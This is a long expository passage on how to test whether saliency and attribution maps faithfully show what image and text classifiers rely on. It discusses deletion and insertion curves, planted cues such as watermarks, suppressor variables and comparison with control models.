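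*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) objects that scoring maps against a box around the object assumes the model uses only what is inside the box. It instead arranges images of different classes in a grid and counts the whole cell of the right class as correct. A map that marks the water around a boat then gets full credit if the water is in the right cell, but the grid cannot show whether the map should have marked the boat instead.

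A map that scores each patch by the exact probability of the class given that patch may still fail to recover the object's outline, as Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) proved in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. Suppose the probability of "boat" is 0.9 for a patch of hull, 0.7 for water and 0.6 for a mast, because masts also resemble flagpoles. Any threshold low enough to include the mast also includes the water. Choe and colleagues suggest adding training images that weaken the link between the object and its background, such as images of water without ducks in their example. Unlike redrawing the mask, which changes only the score, this changes what the classifier can learn.

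Outlines are the right answer when the task is to locate an object, but they are a fairer test of whether maps are faithful for some classes than for others. Li's results suggest that an outline is a more reasonable target for dogs than for aeroplanes, although steady accuracy does not prove that a classifier ignores the background. A benchmark that averages over both classes could penalise correct maps of aeroplanes and wrongly count this against the attribution method.

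Swapping backgrounds first would show for which classes this is likely to happen. For those classes, it makes more sense to report how much of the map falls on the object and how much on its context, as *Lost in Context* (2024) does, than to count the context as an error.

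## How can an implausible map be shown to be correct?

A map that highlights the corner of a photograph or the snow behind a dog may reveal a shortcut, or it may be wrong. Researchers can check by changing the suspected cue, or by deleting pixels in the order the map ranks them, and seeing how the classifier's output changes. They can also test the attribution method on a network they have trained to use a cue they chose.

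### Changing the suspected cue

If the map marks something that has a name, the most direct check is to hide it and run the model again. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate this for cues described in words. For "smiling", a vision-language model finds the 50 photographs that best match the word, then the patches in each that show the smile. The program hides those patches and computes

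influence of the cue = M(x) − M(x̃)

where M(x) is the model's probability for a class given the original photograph, and M(x̃) is its probability with the cue hidden. If the probability of "male" falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the influence of the smile is 0.25. The calculation needs only the model's output, so a faulty attribution method can't distort it. It also works for models that write captions. Tokas and colleagues found that several of these tended to write about men when a picture contained a tie or a toaster, and about women when it contained a cake or a hair dryer.

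Hiding a cue requires replacing it with something else. For each image, the program chooses from seven fillers, including blur, black, white and the average colour, and uses the one that, according to the vision-language model, best removes the cue. This rule is sensible, but the classifier under test may react to a black patch in ways the vision-language model does not.

A copyright tag avoids most of this difficulty. It covers few pixels, so the picture still looks like an ordinary photograph after editing. It doesn't overlap the horse, so removing it leaves everything else that identifies the animal, and an experimenter can fill the gap with the surrounding grass or sand without putting the tag back. The experimenter can also paste the tag into a picture of a car, or compare its effect with that of random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letter markers on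 X-rays.

Snow is much harder to test. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) considers a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted background, it paints more snow, so the cue remains. If it fills in the deleted dog, it paints snow there too and adds to the evidence for "husky". Painting the background grey would remove the snow but produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. Contrast and texture are harder still to test, because nobody can cut them out of an image.

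A classifier may still use a cue even if removing that cue doesn't change its output. Suppose a classifier labels an image "horse" whenever it detects a tag or a hurdle, and a photograph contains both. Removing either one alone leaves the label unchanged. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to removal tests in general in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* Adding the tag to a picture that has neither cue would reveal its effect, which is one reason to test by adding cues as well as removing them.

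Someone also has to suspect the cue first, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, nobody can anticipate every artefact in a dataset.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion tests don't require anyone to name a cue, because the map gives the order in which to change the pixels. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the versions that most researchers now use. They wanted an alternative to scoring maps against bounding boxes, which penalises a correct map if the classifier uses the background.

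The supplementary material for *RISE* sets out the deletion test as a short program:

1. Record the model's probability for the class on the full image.
2. Set the N pixels with the highest map scores to zero, and record the probability again.
3. Repeat with the next N pixels until the whole image is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

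In the deletion test, a low area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high area is good.

In the earlier example, the image has 10,000 pixels, of which the horse's box covers 3,000 and the copyright tag 100. We can assume the probability of "horse" is 0.9 with the tag and 0.1 without it. With a map that ranks the tag first, the probability falls once 1% of the pixels are gone, and the area is about 0.10. With a map that ranks the whole box first and the tag next, the probability stays at 0.9 until 30% of the pixels are gone, and the area is about 0.34. The map that ranks the tag first therefore does better on the deletion test, although it would rank last on a human-agreement benchmark.

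Contrary to the example's assumption, blank pixels can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the pixels restored to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may label the image "balloon". They chose a blurred canvas for insertion because it avoids such sharp edges. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

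The choice of filler can decide which attribution method scores best, even for a model as simple as a weighted sum. If the score is 2a + b, with pixel values a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, setting a to zero changes the score by 0.2 and setting b to zero changes it by 0.9, so b matters more. If the pixels are instead perturbed with random noise that adds 0.5 on average, the average change is 1.0 for a and 0.5 for b, so a matters more. Picard and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, Integrated Gradients and RISE are among the best possible methods when the filler is zero, and plain gradient maps are among the best when the filler is uniform noise.

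They found the same instability in real networks, using 11 fillers and more than 20,000 maps. The ranking of attribution methods on the deletion test varied widely with the filler. The insertion rankings were steadier, but on average 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured inside the network. A method could score well on insertion by quickly making a strange image less strange. Fillers that removed more information generally also made the images more unnatural. The researchers reduced but did not eliminate this trade-off by using a filler image computed separately for each network to bring the activity in that network's second-to-last layer close to zero.

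A study of breast scans shows how much this can matter in practice. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a vision transformer to sort MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They ran the deletion test on 116 test scans, removing patches in steps of 5%, with four kinds of replacement. Black and white patches had values outside the range of any test scan. A third filler was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth approach, attention masking, used no filler and instead excluded the chosen patches from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

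| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights. First place changes between the last two rows, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the change shows little. The top row is more informative. With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.176.

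The black patches probably ruined the classifier's predictions almost immediately, wherever they were placed. Every figure in that column is close to one third, which is about what a classifier with three classes would average if it had lost all useful information. Someone who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps had much to do with the model.

Attention masking looks like the best of the four, and Poolpol and colleagues used it for their remaining tests. However, it works only on transformers, and a scan with most of its patches missing may still be unfamiliar to the network. The order of the top two methods also depended on how much of the curve was included. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM, with areas of 0.110 and 0.117 respectively.

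In the malignant scan that the researchers show, all the methods in the table highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse, so someone judging by eye might have thought it the worst.

The most useful way to check a single odd map is to compare its deletion order with random orders on the same image, using several fillers. If the probability drops much earlier in the map's order with every filler, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one filler.

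Deletion and insertion can still disagree for a reason unrelated to fillers. The classifier that accepts either a tag or a hurdle answers "horse" when shown the tag alone, so a map that marks only the tag does well on insertion. The same map does badly on deletion, because removing the tag doesn't change the answer while the hurdle is there. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study two closely related measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and a third that checks whether the scores predict changes in the output. They prove that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

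They conclude that people have to justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose. That seems right for the tag too. Someone worried that a pasted tag could fool the classifier needs to know whether the tag is sufficient, while someone worried about how the classifier will do on photographs without tags needs to know whether the tag is necessary.

### Planting a cue to know the right answer

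Deletion curves estimate what the model uses, and the estimate can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues wanted cases where they knew the correct answer beforehand. They didn't rely on human judgement for that answer, because agreement with people shows only that a map is plausible. One of their examples is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Its maps are smoother and easier to read than plain gradient maps, but nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth.

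Their design has two steps. They first reassign the labels, keeping each one with probability r and otherwise switching it to the other class. At r = 0.5 the labels are random, and nothing in the original photographs predicts them. They then add a cue, such as a watermark, to the images of one class. A classifier that ignores the cue can expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

so a network that reaches 95% when r = 0.5 must be using the cue.

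Weakening the original labels is the important step because a network might not use a cue that predicts the label perfectly if the rest of the picture predicts it too. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier test by Adebayo and colleagues, where a network could recognise dogs and birds from either the animals alone or the planted backgrounds.

To score a map, they calculate

Attr% = Σ_(i in F) |s_i| / Σ_(all i) |s_i|

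where s_i is the map's score for pixel i and F is the region where the cue can appear. This is nearly the same formula as the share of relevance inside a human mask. The difference is that F surrounds what the model is known to use. F also covers that region in images without the cue, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other class.

The researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species, with random labels and one of five cues: a watermark, blurring, or a change in brightness, hue or noise. About 70% of the networks passed 95% accuracy. A correct map for one of these networks should have an Attr% close to 100, but none of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. LIME hides random segments of the image and fits a simple model to the results, while SHAP approximates the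 Shapley value, a way of dividing credit. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a map of random scores.

How well the methods worked depended heavily on the kind of cue. They often marked a watermark that was present but did not show when its absence mattered. SHAP marked large watermarks better than small ones, but people need the most help with cues they can't easily see.

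In another experiment, the researchers raised r so that the original labels kept some of their predictive value. A nearly perfect classifier could then use both the birds and the cue. Under the Shapley value, the cue should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 80% when r is 0.7. SHAP is designed to approximate that value, but its maps followed the expected decline only for watermarks.

### The same test on text

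Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used planted cues to test heatmaps over words. They added examples, equal to 20% of the real data, in which special tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the others, a token did so only if a second one was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the tokens. Models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on new examples with planted tokens. Models trained on the original data were right on 50% of those examples, so the other words did not help predict the label.

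The researchers then looked at the top one or two words in each heatmap, depending on how many tokens the shortcut used, and calculated what share of them were planted. The table gives the range across three datasets and three types of shortcut. The LSTM is an older kind of language network, and BERT is a transformer.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
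| Gradient times input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.67–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

For BERT, the size of the gradient recovered the cue almost every time, although some researchers had dismissed that method as too simple. Averaging the gradient's components instead cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked perfectly for single tokens in the LSTM, but its precision fell as low as 0.35 for pairs, and it did badly throughout with BERT. So a method's success on one model and one kind of shortcut did not reliably predict its success on another.

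### A network with weights set by hand

A network may use only part of a planted cue. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. A test that required maps to mark both sets of objects would have rejected a correct map. This is less of a problem for Attr%, because a map that marks only part of the planted region still gets full credit.

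Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting every network weight themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and names the most common foreground colour in an image. Its first part detects a few exact colours and the rest counts the pixels of each, so the researchers know which pixels count for or against every answer. They then scored each saliency method by how completely its map covered those pixels and how little else it marked. A method passed if the combined score reached 0.5 out of 1.

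| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | With the true background colour as baseline | With black as baseline |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | With the true background colour as filler | With black as filler |
| LIME | With segments from the program SAM | With segments from an older program |
| DeepSHAP | At finding the pixels that mattered | At telling evidence for a class from evidence against it |
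| Grad-CAM | At finding evidence for a class | Not designed to show evidence against it |

The background was a very dark grey, 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. People would hardly notice the difference from black, but it determined whether Integrated Gradients passed.

Because the right answer was known, the researchers could also use this network to check the deletion and insertion tests. They ranked the attribution methods by their true accuracy and compared that ranking with each test's. For deletion, the rank correlation was 0.61 when unfamiliar colours had no effect on the network, and 0.47 when they caused unpredictable outputs, as they might in a trained network. For insertion, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02, which means the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one when outputs were unpredictable.

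### A white square in the corner

A planted cue is most informative when a second network has not learned it. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written with AI assistance, gives a small example. One network learned to tell cats from cars using ordinary photographs. Another learned from the same photographs with a white square, 5 by 5 pixels, in the top-left corner of every car image. The last two columns show how often the highest point of the map fell inside the square's position:

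| Training photographs | Test photographs | Accuracy | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | With square | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Square on cars | With square | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Square on cars | Without square | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The drop in accuracy from 98% to 63% shows, without any map, that the second network relied on the square, which both methods recovered. The first row matters just as much, because it shows that a bright square doesn't attract the peak of these maps when the network hasn't learned to use it. This doesn't hold in every experiment. Clark and colleagues found that a watermark on a dog photograph was clearly visible in the maps of networks that had never been trained on watermarked images.

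The last row is puzzling because Grad-CAM's maps usually peaked in a corner that contained no square. Birchfield takes this as a sign that Grad-CAM is the more reliable of the two detectors. The network may well have treated an empty corner as evidence of a cat, in which case the maps were right. But the notes don't show where the ordinary network's maps peaked on photographs without the square, so we can't rule out that Grad-CAM sometimes favours an empty corner for other reasons. Changing the contents of that corner and measuring the network's output would show whether the network used the empty corner as evidence.

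### From planted cues to natural ones

A saliency method's failure to find a planted cue is more informative than its success. If the method can't find a cue we know the network depends on, we have little reason to trust it when the cue is unknown. Success shows only that the method worked for that network and that cue. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat their test as a way to rule methods out, not to certify them.

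Natural shortcuts are often less clear-cut than planted ones. The white square appeared on every car and never on a cat, whereas the copyright tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse images, and the classifier also used hurdles and other equipment. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) comes closer to the natural case by varying how many training images of horses and zebras carried a planted watermark. With watermarks on 25% of the images, accuracy changed by only 3.6% when the watermark was missing, but LRP already ranked it between second and third, on average, among 12 parts of the image. With watermarks on all the images, its average rank was about 1.5 and accuracy changed by 50%. This suggests that LRP can pick up a watermark even when it is far from dominating the classifier's answers. But a watermark is a compact object, so the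 result is weak evidence about how LRP handles shortcuts such as snow or contrast.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before an audit, in which the auditor trains a model that is sure to use a known cue and checks whether the chosen method marks it. The trial should use the same kind of model as the audit, and a cue about as large, visible and frequent as the one the auditor fears, because results vary so much. For the horse classifier, the auditor would add a tag to a fifth of a set of untagged horse photographs, train one Fisher vector classifier on the altered set and another on the untagged originals, and compute LRP maps for both. The edits have already shown that the real tag could change the classifier's answer. The trial would show whether LRP also leaves a tag unmarked when the classifier ignores it.

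## Do maps highlight a watermark because the model uses it?

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues published an experiment much like the trial just described. They wanted to know whether the copyright tag stood out in the horse classifier's map because the classifier had learned to use it. In their experiment, the maps highlighted a watermark in every group of networks, including those that had learned nothing from it.

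### One watermark, three kinds of training

The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 pixels square. The watermark, a light, translucent logo with a line of text, covered about 12% of the image near the top. In the "tied" version of the dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the "balanced" version, half of each class had it, so it gave no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks.

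Clark and colleagues trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the average AUC:

| Training images | Tied test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The tied networks' AUC fell by 0.13 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had clearly learned to use it. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three kinds of image.

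The researchers then put the watermark on every test photograph and compared the maps with those of the same photographs without it. They used five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from gradients) and Deconvolution (an early method that runs signals backwards through the network). Their measure was the relative importance of the watermarked area:

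RIW = [ (1/|W|) Σ_(i in W) |a_i| ] / [ (1/D) Σ_(all i) |a_i| ]

W is the set of watermark pixels, D is the number of pixels in the image, and |a_i| is the absolute value of pixel i's score. An RIW of 1 means the watermark's pixels score the same as the average pixel. An RIW of 2 means they score twice as much, which gives the watermark about 24% of the map's total.

Clark and colleagues set out five hypotheses in advance:

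| Hypothesis | Expected pattern in the maps |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | RIW is much higher in the tied networks than in the others |
| Suppression | RIW is much higher in the balanced networks than in those trained without watermarks |
| Outliers | RIW is high only in networks that never saw a watermark in training |
| Salience | RIW is high in all networks whenever the image has a watermark |
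| None of these, or a mixture | Some other pattern |

Under the first hypothesis, the tied networks should also have a high RIW for photographs without the watermark. The watermark always appeared in the same place, so its absence there indicated a cat as reliably as its presence indicated a dog.

### What the maps marked

These are the average RIW values for watermarked photographs. The last two rows do not depend on any network. One is an edge filter, and the other uses the photograph's brightness as the map.

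| Method | Tied | Balanced | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε version | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ version | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Photograph | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 with every method and kind of training. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained 45% of the variation in RIW for Deconvolution and up to 67% for the ε version of LRP. Whether the training watermarks were tied or balanced explained only 2% or 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied between images.

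The salience hypothesis fits these figures best. However, the training setting explained 8–31% of the variation when the comparison included the networks trained without watermarks. These networks had the highest RIW, so novelty probably plays some part. Clark and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out either novelty or informativeness.

The 3% figure also understates the effect of training because it includes photographs without watermarks, for which training made little difference. The published averages and standard errors imply that, for watermarked photographs alone, whether training was tied or balanced would explain roughly 10–20% of the variation. That is still far too little for an auditor to notice in a single map. With Integrated Gradients, the watermark received about 22% of the total in the tied networks and 20% in the balanced ones.

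### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

A watermark adds sharp edges and brightens the area it covers. To separate these effects, the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information as before, and the new networks classified them about as well as the original ones had.

The edge filter gave the same result as before, because reversing the encoding does not change the size of an edge. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still gave a higher RIW when the watermark was present. For Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP, the watermark now lowered RIW in every training setting. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal in the tied and balanced networks.

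For Integrated Gradients, the likely reason is that a pixel's score depends on its distance from the baseline, which is usually zero. A bright pixel is far from zero in the ordinary encoding and can get a large score, but in the reversed encoding it is close to zero, so its score will be small even if the network depends on it. The same problem made Integrated Gradients fail on the hand-built colour-counting network when the baseline was black.

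A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In one version, the researchers tied lightness to class by darkening half the animal photographs and brightening half the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images had an AUC of 0.968 on similar images but only 0.643 when lightness no longer predicted the class.

If maps showed what these networks had learned, the lightness channel should have stood out in both dark and bright images, but only in the tied networks. Deconvolution showed this pattern. The other four methods assigned the lightness channel more importance in brighter images than in darker ones, regardless of how the network was trained.

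This is good evidence that pixel values affect the maps, but weaker evidence that the maps missed a shortcut. The lightness channel also contains most of the shapes in a photograph, so every network had to use it. The measure cannot distinguish reliance on those shapes from reliance on overall brightness.

### Suppressor variables

A watermark can help a network classify an image even if the watermark itself doesn't predict the class. If lettering covers a cat's ear, the network can recognize the ear more accurately by first correcting for the lettering. The watermark is then a suppressor variable, which has no statistical association with the label but helps the model interpret something that does.

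*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Age therefore improves the prediction, even though age alone does not predict the disease.

Their simplest mathematical example has two inputs:

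x₁ = y − x₂

Here y is the quantity to predict, and x₂ is unrelated to it. The model f = x₁ + x₂ recovers y exactly. Suppose y is 1 and x₂ is 3, so x₁ is −2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ a score of −2 and the suppressor, x₂, a larger score of 3.

A deletion test would support that score, because setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to −2. But if x₂ had really been 5 instead of 3, x₁ would have been −4 and the output would still have been 1. The model depends on x₂ as an input, but only to cancel x₂'s effect on x₁.

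*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes other cases of such large scores, in which a linear model gives the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative input. Haufe and colleagues list many methods that mark suppressors, including plain gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They argue that deletion tests have the same fault, because methods score higher on them for marking suppressors.

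Whether this is a fault depends on what the map is for. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the target. The score for x₂ is wrong by that definition, but it correctly describes the function x₁ + x₂. A map that left x₂ out would hide that tampering with x₂ alone changes the output. For an auditor looking for shortcuts, though, a marked suppressor can easily be a false alarm, as with age in the blood pressure model, which would get worse if age were removed.

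Suppression does not seem to be the main reason for the watermark results. If it were, the balanced networks should have had a higher RIW than the networks trained without watermarks, but they had a lower one with every method.

### An informative cue and a cue the model responds to

Clark and colleagues call the watermark informative if it predicted the class in the training data. Faithfulness concerns whether the model's output depends on the watermark, which can happen even if the network had no opportunity to learn from it.

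The networks trained without watermarks seem to have used the watermark anyway. Their AUC fell from 0.898 on ordinary photographs to 0.871 on balanced ones and 0.847 on tied ones, so the watermark changed some scores enough to rank cats and dogs in the wrong order. It may have pushed scores towards "cat", since the AUC was lowest on the tied photographs, where most of the watermarked animals were dogs, but results varied considerably between networks. A faithful map of such a network should give the watermark some importance, so the high RIW of these networks is poor evidence that their maps were wrong.

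The balanced networks are a better test. Their AUC hardly depended on whether the test images had watermarks, yet their maps marked the watermark almost as strongly as the tied networks' maps did. But AUC is an indirect measure of a network's response to the watermark, because it measures only how well the network ranks the images. A direct measure would be how much each photograph's class score changed when the watermark was added, which the paper doesn't report.

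RIW also ignores the sign of the scores. Suppose one network's map gives 20 watermark pixels a score of +1 each, and another's gives +1 to ten of them and −1 to the other ten. The watermark contributes 20 to the first network's class score and nothing to the second's, but the absolute values of its pixel scores sum to 20 in both maps. If the absolute scores outside the watermark also have equal sums, RIW is the same for both networks. Signed scores might have separated the tied networks from the balanced ones better.

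The tied networks also relied only partly on the watermark. A classifier that used only the watermark would have had an AUC of 0.80 on tied images and 0.50 on balanced ones. The networks reached 0.923 and 0.790, so they must have used the animals as well. The difference in the maps should therefore be smaller than with the white squares described earlier, which appeared on every car and no cat.

Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that saliency maps track a model's reliance on a cue when that reliance is nearly total. In their bird experiments with random labels, the share of SHAP scores on a watermark rose with accuracy during training. With other methods and cues, the trend was slight or erratic.

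These objections weaken the claim that maps are largely independent of the model, but maps can still highlight things the model barely uses. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it to a photograph barely changed any of the network's class scores. In over 80% of images, most of the methods they tested, including Integrated Gradients, still gave the patch much more importance than the scenery it replaced. Grad-CAM and plain gradients, which Clark and colleagues didn't test, did better. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also report false alarms in networks that rarely changed their answer when a tag was added.

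Maps can contain information about what a network learned, even if people can't see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks that used a planted cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another program to tell the two groups apart from a single Integrated Gradients map. On networks it had not seen before, the program was right 72–83% of the time for one set of simple computer-generated shapes and 99–100% for another. It often succeeded even when the image did not contain the cue. These results show that the maps depended on the network, but they don't prove that the maps showed reliance on the cue, because the program may have detected other effects of the different training.

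### What this means for the copyright tag

According to Clark and colleagues, the horse case was persuasive because LRP marked a watermark and that watermark turned out to be more common in one class. Their results show that LRP would probably have marked the watermark even if the classifier had ignored it.

Their account leaves out the tests that removed and added the tag, which did not depend on maps. The new results matter more for claims based mainly on maps, such as how often the tag determined the answer across the whole class.

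The original study also compared two models' maps of the same photograph. The Fisher vector classifier's map marked the tag, while the neural network's map marked the horse and rider. Salience alone does not easily explain this difference, because if maps responded only to the picture, both should have marked the tag. The comparison is imperfect because the network received a smaller image and each model needed its own version of LRP.

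The experiment tested small convolutional networks with each attribution method at its default settings, and it is also unclear how far the new results extend beyond such networks. As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a reply or a replication. The April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe and colleagues) cites the findings, but three of the four people who produced them also co-wrote that paper.

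### Comparing with a control model

The experiment suggests a better way to use maps. An auditor who suspects a watermark can compute maps for the same photograph with and without it, then do the same with a control model that has not learned to use it. The quantity of interest is

D = (RIW with − RIW without, suspect model) − (RIW with − RIW without, control model)

The first difference removes the importance that part of the photograph receives even without the watermark. Subtracting the control model's difference then removes the importance the watermark receives just because it is conspicuous.

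With the tied networks as suspects and the balanced ones as controls, D is 0.74 − 0.65 = 0.09 for Integrated Gradients and 1.02 − 0.72 = 0.30 for the αβ version of LRP. Both are small, but differences of this size were statistically clear over the 1,440 test photographs. The αβ version gave the highest RIW in networks trained without watermarks, but it also best separates the tied networks from the balanced ones.

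The control networks have to be trained on images that include the watermark equally often in each class, so that they are exposed to it but cannot use it to predict the label. If they are instead trained without watermarks, D for Integrated Gradients becomes 0.74 − 1.19 = −0.45, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the tied networks relied on the watermark less than the controls did.

Yang and Kim had already compared maps between models in a similar way. They pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7% but did not harm the scene network's, so a good method should give the objects much more importance in the object network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the map methods, while Guided Backpropagation gave the objects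 similar importance in both networks.

Comparing a model with a normal one can still miss a problem. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) found that existing methods could distinguish starkly abnormal models from normal ones but struggled with subtler abnormalities. The methods also often failed to identify the images that caused the abnormal behaviour, such as those with a spurious cue.

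To train a control, an auditor needs the training data and a cue that they can add or remove. Without a control, the auditor can still compare the suspect model's class score for a photograph with and without the watermark. If the score barely changes but the map strongly highlights the watermark, the auditor should suspect a false alarm, unless another cue in the photograph may be keeping the score high.

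## Does a plausible map show that the model is sound?

A map centred on the object does not show that the model is sound, though an auditor will probably take it as a good sign and move on to the next image. The map may be unfaithful and highlight the object whatever the model does. Even a faithful map can look right when the model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut may lie on the object itself.

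### Shortcuts that lie on the object or have no location

Before training a network on brain scans, researchers often use software to remove the skull from the images, which leaves the brain on a black background. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reports that this step improved a network's results but also led it to use features such as brain volume. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, also show that brain shape can be used to classify scans.

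A plausible map can hardly show that the model is sound. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, so in a brain scan with a black background, all the relevance falls on the brain no matter what the network has learned. The map would get a perfect score when compared with an outline of the brain.

Whether brain volume is a shortcut depends on the network's purpose, as with the water under boats. Brain volume is a well-established sign of Alzheimer's disease, but it would be a shortcut if doctors wanted the network to detect tissue changes that they can't otherwise measure.

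Colour causes a similar problem. In the ColoredMNIST test, each handwritten digit has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are reversed in the test images. A correct map would mark the digit's strokes whether the network used their colour or their shape.

Some cues have no location. A tint covers the whole photograph, and the strength of an MRI scanner's magnet affects the whole scan. Suppose a classifier scores an image by its average redness and nothing else. The object covers 30% of the image and has a red value of 0.9, while the background has a red value of 0.2. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scores each pixel in proportion to its redness, so the share of relevance on the object is

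(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

About two thirds of the relevance falls on the object, although the classifier would give the same answer if the red pixels were scattered at random.

### Training a model to match human masks

If maps show what a model relies on, it seems natural to correct the model by correcting its maps. Researchers call this explanation-guided learning. The best-known version, a 2017 method named Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

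loss = classification error + λ · Σ_(p outside the mask) (∂f/∂x_p)²

Here f is the model's output, x_p is pixel p, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is small when the model's gradient map has low scores outside the human mask.

Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, compare several such methods on digits. In one test, a grey patch near the border indicates the digit during training. The other test is ColoredMNIST. The table gives accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer helps:

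| Training | Patch near the border | Colour of the digit |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.8% | 0.1% |
| RRR | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Penalty on groups of pixels | 97.2% | 31.0% |
| Maps aligned with a mask of the digit | 96.2% | 64.9% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The accuracy is only 0.1% because a network that relies on colour gets almost every digit wrong once the colours are reversed.

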